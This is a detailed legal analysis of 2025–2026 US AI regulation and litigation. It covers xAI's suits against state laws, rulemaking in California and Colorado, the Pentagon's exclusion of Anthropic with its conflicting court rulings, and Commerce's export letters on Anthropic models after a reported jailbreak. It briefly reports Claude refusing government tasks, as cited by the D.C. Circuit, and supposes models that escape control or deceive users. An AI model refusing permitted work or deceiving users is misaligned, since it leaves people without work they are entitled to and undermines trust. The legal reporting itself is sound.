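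In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024 because it probably violated the First Amendment. The law covered satire and political criticism, and the state had less restrictive ways to deal with election lies, including existing defamation law and replies from the candidates. In August 2025 he struck that law down and held that the second law conflicted with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The preemption argument succeeded because Congress had passed a statute on the subject, which it has not done for most state AI laws.

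A 2026 Minnesota law prohibits "nudification" technology, which creates realistic intimate images of people from ordinary photos, and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, and argued that it restricted too much lawful speech. A judge refused a temporary order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law's passage to sue. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he said "without hesitation" that the balance favored the state.

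The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, and xAI appealed the same day, so the outcome is weak evidence that content bans are safe from First Amendment challenges. But Minnesota has a stronger case than California had, because a fake nude picture of a private person, made without consent, receives less protection than political satire.

### Rules made under state procedure acts

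States have their own versions of the APA, which apply when a state agency fills in the details of a statute. California's privacy agency spent years on rules for automated decisions under a statutory provision that *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes as essentially a placeholder.

California's Administrative Procedure Act is stricter than the federal one in some ways. An agency must summarize and answer every objection or recommendation about its proposal, not only the significant ones, and estimate the economic effects of a major rule. A separate agency, the Office of Administrative Law, then checks that the rule is authorized, necessary and clear, and a rule it rejects does not take effect.

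The agency formally proposed its rules in November 2024. Businesses, legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom objected to their cost and breadth, and in May 2025 the agency published a much narrower version. The first draft covered software that substantially helped a person decide, while the revised one covered only software that replaced or substantially replaced human judgment. The agency also dropped requirements for targeted advertising and for some uses of personal data to train AI. The Office of Administrative Law approved the rules in September 2025, and the duties for automated decisions begin on January 1, 2027.

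That change matters when, for example, an employer uses software to rank job applicants, but a trained recruiter reads the ranking and the applications and may choose anyone. California's final rules would probably not apply, because a person is making the decision. Colorado's new law probably would, because it covers a ranking that plays more than a trivial part in the decision and affects the outcome. The comment process affected the scope of California's rules more than any of xAI's lawsuits has affected a law still in force.

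Colorado is going through a similar process much faster. SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, after public comments and at least one hearing. His office published a draft on August 11 that extended duties to "midstream" developers and set standards for meaningful human review, according to Byte Back (2026). He revised it on October 6 and held the hearing on October 26. Business groups asked for more time, while EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

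Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber welcomed several changes but said that parts of the revised draft still went beyond the statute. A business could make that objection in state court after the rules become final. The Chamber also complained that the attorney general, when asked for a later deadline, said only that he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations." It wanted this written into the rules because such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions. Exporters had the same problem when the Commerce Department promised not to enforce the diffusion rule.

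### Which duties have survived

| Duty | What the courts decided | What happened without a ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose training data (California) | Refused to block it, appeal pending | Nothing, and the law is in force |
| Prevent bias (Colorado, 2024) | Nothing about its validity | An enforcement pause, then repeal before it took effect |
| Explain decisions and offer human review (Colorado, 2026) | Nothing about its validity | The pause on enforcement still applies |
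| No deceptive election content (California) | Struck down under the First Amendment | |
| Platforms must remove or label election fakes (California) | Struck down under section 230 | |
| No nudification tools (Minnesota) | Refused to block it because xAI sued late, appeal filed | Nothing, and the law is in force |

Disclosure requirements have fared best in court, although that result rests on one district judge's early ruling. Colorado's duty to prevent bias is no longer in force, but no court ruled against it, and *xAI v. Weiser* set no precedent that would prevent another state from adopting it. The Justice Department might join a suit against that state, however, and a small state may decide that the duty isn't worth years of litigation.

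These cases have not resolved the issues raised by laws on catastrophic risk from advanced models. None of xAI's three suits challenges California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious safety incidents to the state. A challenger could cite the Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling on social media reports and argue that describing a catastrophic risk means taking a position in a scientific and political dispute. The states could reply that a developer chooses its own protocol and only has to describe it accurately.

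Incident-reporting requirements should be easier to defend. A report that a model escaped its developer's control is a statement of fact, and the developer sends it to the government instead of publishing it. Companies in other industries already report accidents and defects this way. A state would have more trouble defending a law that required developers to publish the state's view of how dangerous their models are, or that decided which answers a model may give.

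## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic: two statutes, two courts, two results

The companies that challenged state AI laws could not use the APA, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could use it in March 2026 after the Pentagon excluded the company from military work as a "supply chain risk." The Pentagon relied on two similar statutes that send lawsuits to different courts. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on September 25. No other federal action against an AI developer has been litigated as fully.

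### A dispute over two uses of Claude

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At first the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

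That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and on weapons that operate without human control. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

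The government then acted within a few days:

- On Friday, February 27, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
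- On Monday, March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, completed a four-page memo on the risk.
- On March 3, Hegseth signed the formal designations.
- On March 4, Anthropic received notice of them. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon made one designation under section 3252 of title 10, which grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. That section lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of the department's national security systems. The Pentagon made the other under section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the head of an agency keep a supplier out of the agency's information technology. Both statutes also cover subcontractors.

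A supplier excluded under section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review the exclusion. Section 3252 does not send cases there, so Anthropic could challenge its designation under that section in a district court under the APA. Section 3252 restricts some lawsuits, but Lawfare argued that the restriction does not protect actions beyond the statute's authority or block constitutional claims. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

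### A post on X as final agency action

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Her APA analysis began with whether Hegseth's post was a final agency action. Hegseth had made his ban on business with Anthropic "effective immediately" and ended the post with "This decision is final." Lin held that the post settled the matter and had legal consequences. Law firms had already warned contractors to reconsider working with Anthropic, and the Pentagon could enforce the ban by quietly giving its contracts to other companies.

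The government argued that Hegseth could not have meant the ban literally, since he had no power to impose it. Lin answered that this reasoning would let an agency escape review whenever it exceeded its authority. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban and did not defend it, so Anthropic won on this point.

The post also directed the department to designate Anthropic. Lin called it a close question whether that instruction was final before anyone had done the paperwork, but she did not decide it because the result was the same either way.

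The Government Accountability Office had reasoned similarly about the chip diffusion rule when it found that a press release telling staff not to enforce the rule was itself a rule. In both cases the agency had publicly announced a definite policy, and doing so informally did not exempt it from the legal requirements.

### Why an open contract dispute did not fit the definition

Section 3252 covers the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, deliberately add a harmful function to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions on the provision referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

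Michael argued in a memo that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and therefore met the definition. Lin disagreed, because Congress had written the definition for covert acts and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government then argued that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin found nothing in the record to support that prediction, since months of polite negotiation and one question from an Anthropic executive about a use of Claude did not make sabotage likely.

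Michael had also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. To change the model, it would have to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use. The government did not dispute this. It instead cited the risk that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model, but many software suppliers could try that with an update. Lin wrote that even with maximum deference on national security, the definition required some concrete reason to suspect this particular company.

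### The missing finding and the wrong official

Before excluding a supplier under section 3252, the secretary must determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available." The secretary must also tell the relevant committees of Congress which measures the department considered and why they would not work.

Hegseth signed a statement that repeated the statute's words, and his six letters to the committees were identical and discussed no alternatives. Lin inferred that he had never made a reasoned determination. At least one alternative was obvious, since Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The government said in court that ordinary purchasing powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Michael's memo had not mentioned that problem, and Lin noted that regulations already restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government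 has barred.

The Pentagon's own regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The department instead used one by Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating the contract. He said that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for assessing AI suppliers, but the department had not amended the regulation, so the requirement still applied.

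The government argued that these mistakes were harmless, in part because Hegseth was so committed to his decision. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, a mistake is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. Lin held that Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had received the required analysis, and that Congress might have responded differently to a proper explanation. Under the government's argument, an official could avoid any procedural duty by firmly making up his mind in advance.

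### What the dates showed

Lin also found the designation arbitrary and capricious, partly because the Pentagon's explanation appeared to be a pretext. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday. Michael's memo was ready the next business day, and the designation followed a day later. The government's supporting documents all dated from March 2 or later, except for a contractor's report of February 26. That report came two days after Hegseth's ultimatum and contained no evidence of the claimed risks.

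An official is allowed to favor a result before the formal process begins. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court upheld the decision of an agency that had spent six weeks reconsidering a policy its leaders already disliked. The Pentagon took two business days, and it had documented no supply chain concern about Anthropic in the preceding years.

The government's reasons also changed during the lawsuit. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of new versions. Lin relied on the 2019 census case, in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question.

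Michael's "very close" email was further evidence of pretext, though Lin said she did not need it. It is weaker evidence than the dates, because if the Pentagon was worried about the two restrictions, it could consistently call Anthropic a risk on Tuesday and still hope on Wednesday that the company would drop them. But the government said in a court filing that it feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. A signed contract would not have removed that fear, so the email is hard to reconcile with the government's stated concern.

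### Speech, notice and the claims Anthropic lost

Lin also ruled for Anthropic on two constitutional claims. On one, she held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology," and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons that the risk had grown. The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without criticizing it publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years and the Pentagon first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public.

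The due process claim concerned the lack of warning. The government must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before publicly applying a label that damages its reputation and takes away its right to compete for federal contracts. The government may act first in an emergency, but Lin found no sign of one. She thought a warning would have been useful, since Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about the company's access to installed models.

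Anthropic also won an APA claim against eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and State Departments, that had stopped using its products on Trump's order. It lost a similar claim against five others, including the health department and NASA, because the record did not show that they had made final decisions. Four more bodies, among them the Federal Reserve Board, had taken no part. Lin also rejected the argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Anthropic had cited procurement statutes only in passing, and a claim that a president has exceeded his statutory authority is not a constitutional claim.

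### Vacatur, an injunction and the Hesai case

The government asked Lin to remand without vacatur, which would have kept the designation in force while the Pentagon corrected any errors. She vacated it instead because the errors were serious and the government had not shown that vacatur would cause harm. Her preliminary injunction had already blocked the government's actions for more than five months, since March 26.

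She contrasted the case with *Hesai v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided on August 18. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies" without first giving it a proper chance to respond. The label made Hesai ineligible for certain contracts and financial assistance. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had violated due process, but it remanded without vacatur, so Hesai stayed on the list. Hesai had shown only a procedural error, whereas Anthropic had also shown that its conduct did not fit the statute, which a better procedure could not fix.

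Lin added an injunction because vacatur cancels only agency action. With vacatur alone, Trump's order would have remained, and agencies could have carried it out again. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the government may still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit upholds the other exclusion

In the section 4713 case, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while it considered Anthropic's challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing military purchases during an active conflict. But they sped up the case and heard argument on May 19.

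In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected all of Anthropic's claims. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to disrupt or manipulate its use. Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented such a risk, for three reasons:

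1. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model from performing certain tasks.
2. More than once, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
3. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

This reasoning applies even if Anthropic has no secret plan, because a commander who relies on Claude to process intelligence during an attack has a problem if the model refuses, even when its developer acted on principle. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during important operations.

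In its summary, the majority rejected the constitutional claims more briefly. It found no First Amendment violation because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting stronger regulation of AI. It held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then giving the company a fair chance to object.

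Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the argument in May, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach," as Whitford reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026). She disagreed with the majority about the definition of supply chain risk. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic met the definition, but that was the majority's view, and the summary evidently omits a "not."

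A good textual argument supports reading the definition narrowly. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. Sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction are things an attacker does to a customer's system. Read alongside them, "otherwise manipulate" would mean some other kind of tampering, not limits that a seller discloses before the customer buys. The majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" and did not repeat "maliciously" before "manipulate." But if every deliberate design choice that limits a product is manipulation, the statute covers a great deal of ordinary software.

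### Why the courts disagreed

| | Section 3252 in California | Section 4713 in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance by the statute | Required in advance, except in urgent cases |
| Actions under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
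| Risk the court focused on | Secret sabotage by Anthropic | Claude refusing or failing to work as needed |
| Result | Designation vacated, injunction granted | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The results differ partly because the statutes are worded differently, and both courts could be right about the definitions. Suppose a company sells the Pentagon translation software, openly trains it to refuse interrogation transcripts, and writes the same limit into the contract. Under Lin's reading of section 3252, the company is not a supply chain risk, because it is not an adversary and has hidden nothing. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, the Pentagon could probably exclude the company, because the software might refuse a task when soldiers need it.

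The government had also done much more in the California case. Lin reviewed a permanent ban that covered agencies with no military role, and an order to private companies that no statute allowed. She found that the government had used its governing power to punish, which receives closer First Amendment scrutiny than its choices as a customer. Lin herself accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers, and the D.C. Circuit reviewed only whether the Pentagon could keep one supplier out of its own systems.

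The formal standard of review does little to explain the different results, because Anthropic argued in both courts that the Pentagon had acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, ignored required procedures and violated the Constitution. The judges differed in how much evidence they wanted before they deferred. Lin asked for a concrete reason to suspect Anthropic, while the majority accepted the Pentagon's uncertainty about Claude as a risk in itself. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the argument. But in California the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. Unpredictability alone would therefore justify excluding every AI supplier, so the majority's case against Anthropic in particular has to rest on the company's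 restrictions.

The two courts also described the same kinds of events very differently. The government's main example of a refusal in the California case came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. As for the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor a question, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection. Lin saw a misunderstanding that the parties had cleared up, but the majority thought the Pentagon had reason to doubt that Claude would be available next time.

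The hardest conflict to explain is over notice. Lin relied on *Hesai*, a recent D.C. Circuit decision, to hold that the Pentagon should have warned Anthropic first. Five weeks after *Hesai*, Katsas and Rao, of the same circuit, held that notice right after the Pentagon's decision was enough. Section 4713 allows notice to be delayed for an urgent national security interest, and the country was at war. But Anthropic's terms had been in force for two years, and Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude.

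### Criticism and appeals

Most of the published criticism concerns the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its interpretation, when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what makes a supplier risky. Its joint brief with TechNet (2026) and others argued that the Pentagon had not followed the process in section 4713 and had in effect barred a company from government work without the usual safeguards.

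In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor might do so even for non-military work. That would give Hegseth's ban some of its intended effect, although the government has conceded that he had no authority for it.

The most serious objections to Lin's ruling come from the government's briefs and, indirectly, from the D.C. Circuit majority. If refusing a contract term counts as protected speech whenever the supplier explains the refusal in public, the government may find it risky to drop any outspoken supplier. Lin tried to limit this risk by leaving the Pentagon free to end contracts in the ordinary way. The majority's account of the Pentagon's motive is also plausible, since Amodei had advocated AI safety for years without Anthropic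 losing its contracts, and the Pentagon acted only when he refused the term. That account explains the exclusion better than it explains Trump's ban, which covered agencies that had never asked Anthropic for the term.

Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed the preliminary injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August judgment too.

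### Which procedural duties had an effect

Congress tried to control these powers with definitions, required findings, notices and judicial review, and the definitions mattered most. Lin could enforce the limit set by the word "adversary" in the earlier statute even while deferring to the Pentagon on security. Eight years after that statute, Congress used the words "any person" in section 4713, and the Pentagon won under that section.

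Both statutes require a finding on less intrusive measures. The requirement helped Anthropic in California, where the letters to Congress showed that Hegseth had discussed no alternatives, but Anthropic still lost under section 4713. An official can meet a duty to state a conclusion by copying the statute, but a duty to list the alternatives and explain why they would fail is harder to fake, and a judge can check the explanation.

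The letters informing the congressional committees lacked the required discussion, and the committees did not ask for more. The omission had consequences only because Anthropic sued and a judge read the letters.

Section 4713 requires advance notice to the supplier, but this did not protect Anthropic, because the statute lets the Pentagon postpone notice in urgent cases and the majority accepted its decision to do so. Section 3252 does not require advance notice, yet Anthropic won on that issue under the Constitution. The rule about which official must assess the risk also helped Anthropic. That rule comes from the Pentagon's own regulations, so the Pentagon can amend it to let the research office assess the next AI supplier.

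Congress's choice of court may have mattered as much as any of these duties. Congress sent every challenge under section 4713 to the D.C. Circuit, which prevented Lin from reviewing that exclusion. Anthropic could still get a full decision on its claims. The export control statute doesn't offer that to a company that receives an order like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June 2026.

A broad definition has both advantages and dangers for a safety regulator. Suppose Congress let a hypothetical Office of Model Testing exclude from government use any model that "may not function as intended." The Office could quickly remove a model that had started to deceive its users. But a later head of the Office could use the same words against a developer whose model refuses dangerous requests, because the customer intended it to comply. Requiring advance notice would give that developer a chance to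 object, but after *Hesai*, if the only defect was a missing notice, a court might leave the exclusion in place while the Office gave the developer a hearing.

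## Control of frontier models by letter and voluntary framework

The Pentagon's designations mainly concerned the government's own use of Claude. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted everyone else's use of two newer Anthropic models by sending the company a letter. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of a model at the government's request. Both cases involved frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. By early December, no federal agency had issued a rule on how companies may release them.

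### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security," which directed officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models," according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

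The order also called for a voluntary framework. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early. A software company chosen as a partner could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own products before attackers had access to it. The White House had planned a 90-day window, but R Street, a free-market think tank, reports that Trump dropped it after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies in their competition with China.

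The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Officials therefore cannot use the order as authority for a license, but they keep their powers under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

Early reactions to the order differed over what it lacked. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) wrote in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, published in *Just Security*, that the order created the basic structure of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Heath (2026) objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

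### Eighteen days of export controls

In June an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards in Anthropic's newly released Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassey, told the administration about it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license, "until further notice." The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary. The company had 90 minutes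 to comply, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Protect Democracy, 2026), a brief in a later lawsuit over government records.

Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. The European Union, which had negotiated for weeks to use Mythos, lost it days after Anthropic offered access, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes.

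*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

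On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It did not mention Fable 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but he gave no details.

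The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested this and called it "bad news." No public order required OpenAI to wait for approval before a broad launch. It received that approval by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

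In a third letter on June 30, Lutnick ended the license requirement for both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide on July 1. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision to impose the controls and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### Is answering a query an export?

BIS normally restricts an export by publishing a rule. It can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to get a license for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, often before it published a broader rule. The letter to Anthropic instead applied to every foreign national in the world.

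Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817 of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a separate regulation allows these letters when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Under the letter, Anthropic needed a license to let a Canadian engineer use Fable 5 to check a program for flaws, whether the engineer worked in Toronto or in Boston on a temporary visa. A request from Toronto leads to an export only if something that BIS controls leaves the country. A request from Boston could lead to a "deemed export," because the regulations treat releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. In both cases the model stays on a server and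 the engineer receives only its answer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a model's answer "releases" the model. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access alone to a technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown, BIS also said in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

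The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay draws a close comparison with how the regulations treat software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable form does not count as a deemed export, although an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also takes many queries, so it would not justify treating a single answer as an export of the model.

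Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack program for the engineer in Toronto, that answer might itself be controlled technology. This theory fits the government's stated fear, but it supports restricting only certain answers. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers, and the company and the government disagreed about that.

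Lutnick's choice of regulation was also a problem because neither engineer has any evident connection to a foreign military intelligence service, and Canada is a close ally.

BIS could instead have relied on an entry in its list of controlled items. The *Harvard Law Review* essay describes this as unlikely because it treats the category for model weights, 4E091, as already rescinded. The category was still in the regulations, but it would have been a poor fit, since ordinary users never receive a model's weights. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a holding category for items that BIS has not yet classified. BIS could have used it to publish a technical description of the models that worried it, so every developer would have known what the government considered dangerous. ECRA lets BIS do this without prior comment, though a workable description would still have taken longer to write than a letter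 to one company.

### What was left for a court

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued over the directive on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and that emergency powers law did not authorize the order, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

Because ECRA exempts actions taken under it from APA review, Legion could not argue, as it could have in an ordinary APA case, that Commerce gave no reason for a worldwide restriction or misread the word "export." Congress could not easily cancel the letter either, because the Congressional Review Act does not cover a rule that applies only to one named party.

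Legion could still argue that Commerce had acted beyond its statutory authority. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases in which an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute, so Legion could not have won just by showing that its reading of "export" was better than Commerce's.

A challenger might have had a better argument under section 4817, which requires the government to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process with public comment. Kessler's statement that no interagency review took place would have supported it. The government could have answered that it had identified the technology earlier, or that the military intelligence regulation was enough on its own.

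Constitutional claims also remained possible, and three were plausible:

- **Free speech.** A model's answers are information, and a customer could claim a right to receive them. The government would reply that it was restricting a dangerous tool regardless of anyone's opinions.
- **Due process.** Anthropic had no warning and no chance to respond. Judge Lin later accepted a similar claim in the supply chain case, but there she found no sign of an emergency. In June the government had just received a report of a security flaw.
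- **Retaliation.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, and Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon. On the other hand, the warning came from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to hurt it.

Anthropic was in a much better position than a customer to make the last two claims.

The administration might instead have used economic sanctions, which have sometimes covered cloud services. But those sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars controls on "informational materials." Courts also review sanctions decisions under the APA, whereas ECRA gave the government more protection from judicial review.

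Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. A court can sometimes continue hearing a case after the government stops the challenged conduct if the government might repeat it, but Legion's withdrawal ended this one. No judge decided whether answering a query is an export, so Commerce can rely on the same theory again.

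### A framework that the public cannot read

The White House finished its voluntary framework at the end of July 2026 and declined to publish it. Protect Democracy's brief summarizes press reports of the main terms. The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently does not define that standard clearly. It does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct a 30-day review, during which the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs all access and restricts its own employees' use of it.

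Outsiders had no rule to challenge, so on August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit watchdog, filed Freedom of Information Act requests for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. It sued four federal offices on September 1. The group supports testing, and argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that Americans need to know how the government decides which models to approve.

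The White House said some parts of the evaluation had to stay secret for security reasons. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, a spokesperson also said, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them." Some of those who wanted the text released were friendly to the administration. On September 9, a coalition thanked Trump for his work on AI and asked him to release the text (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

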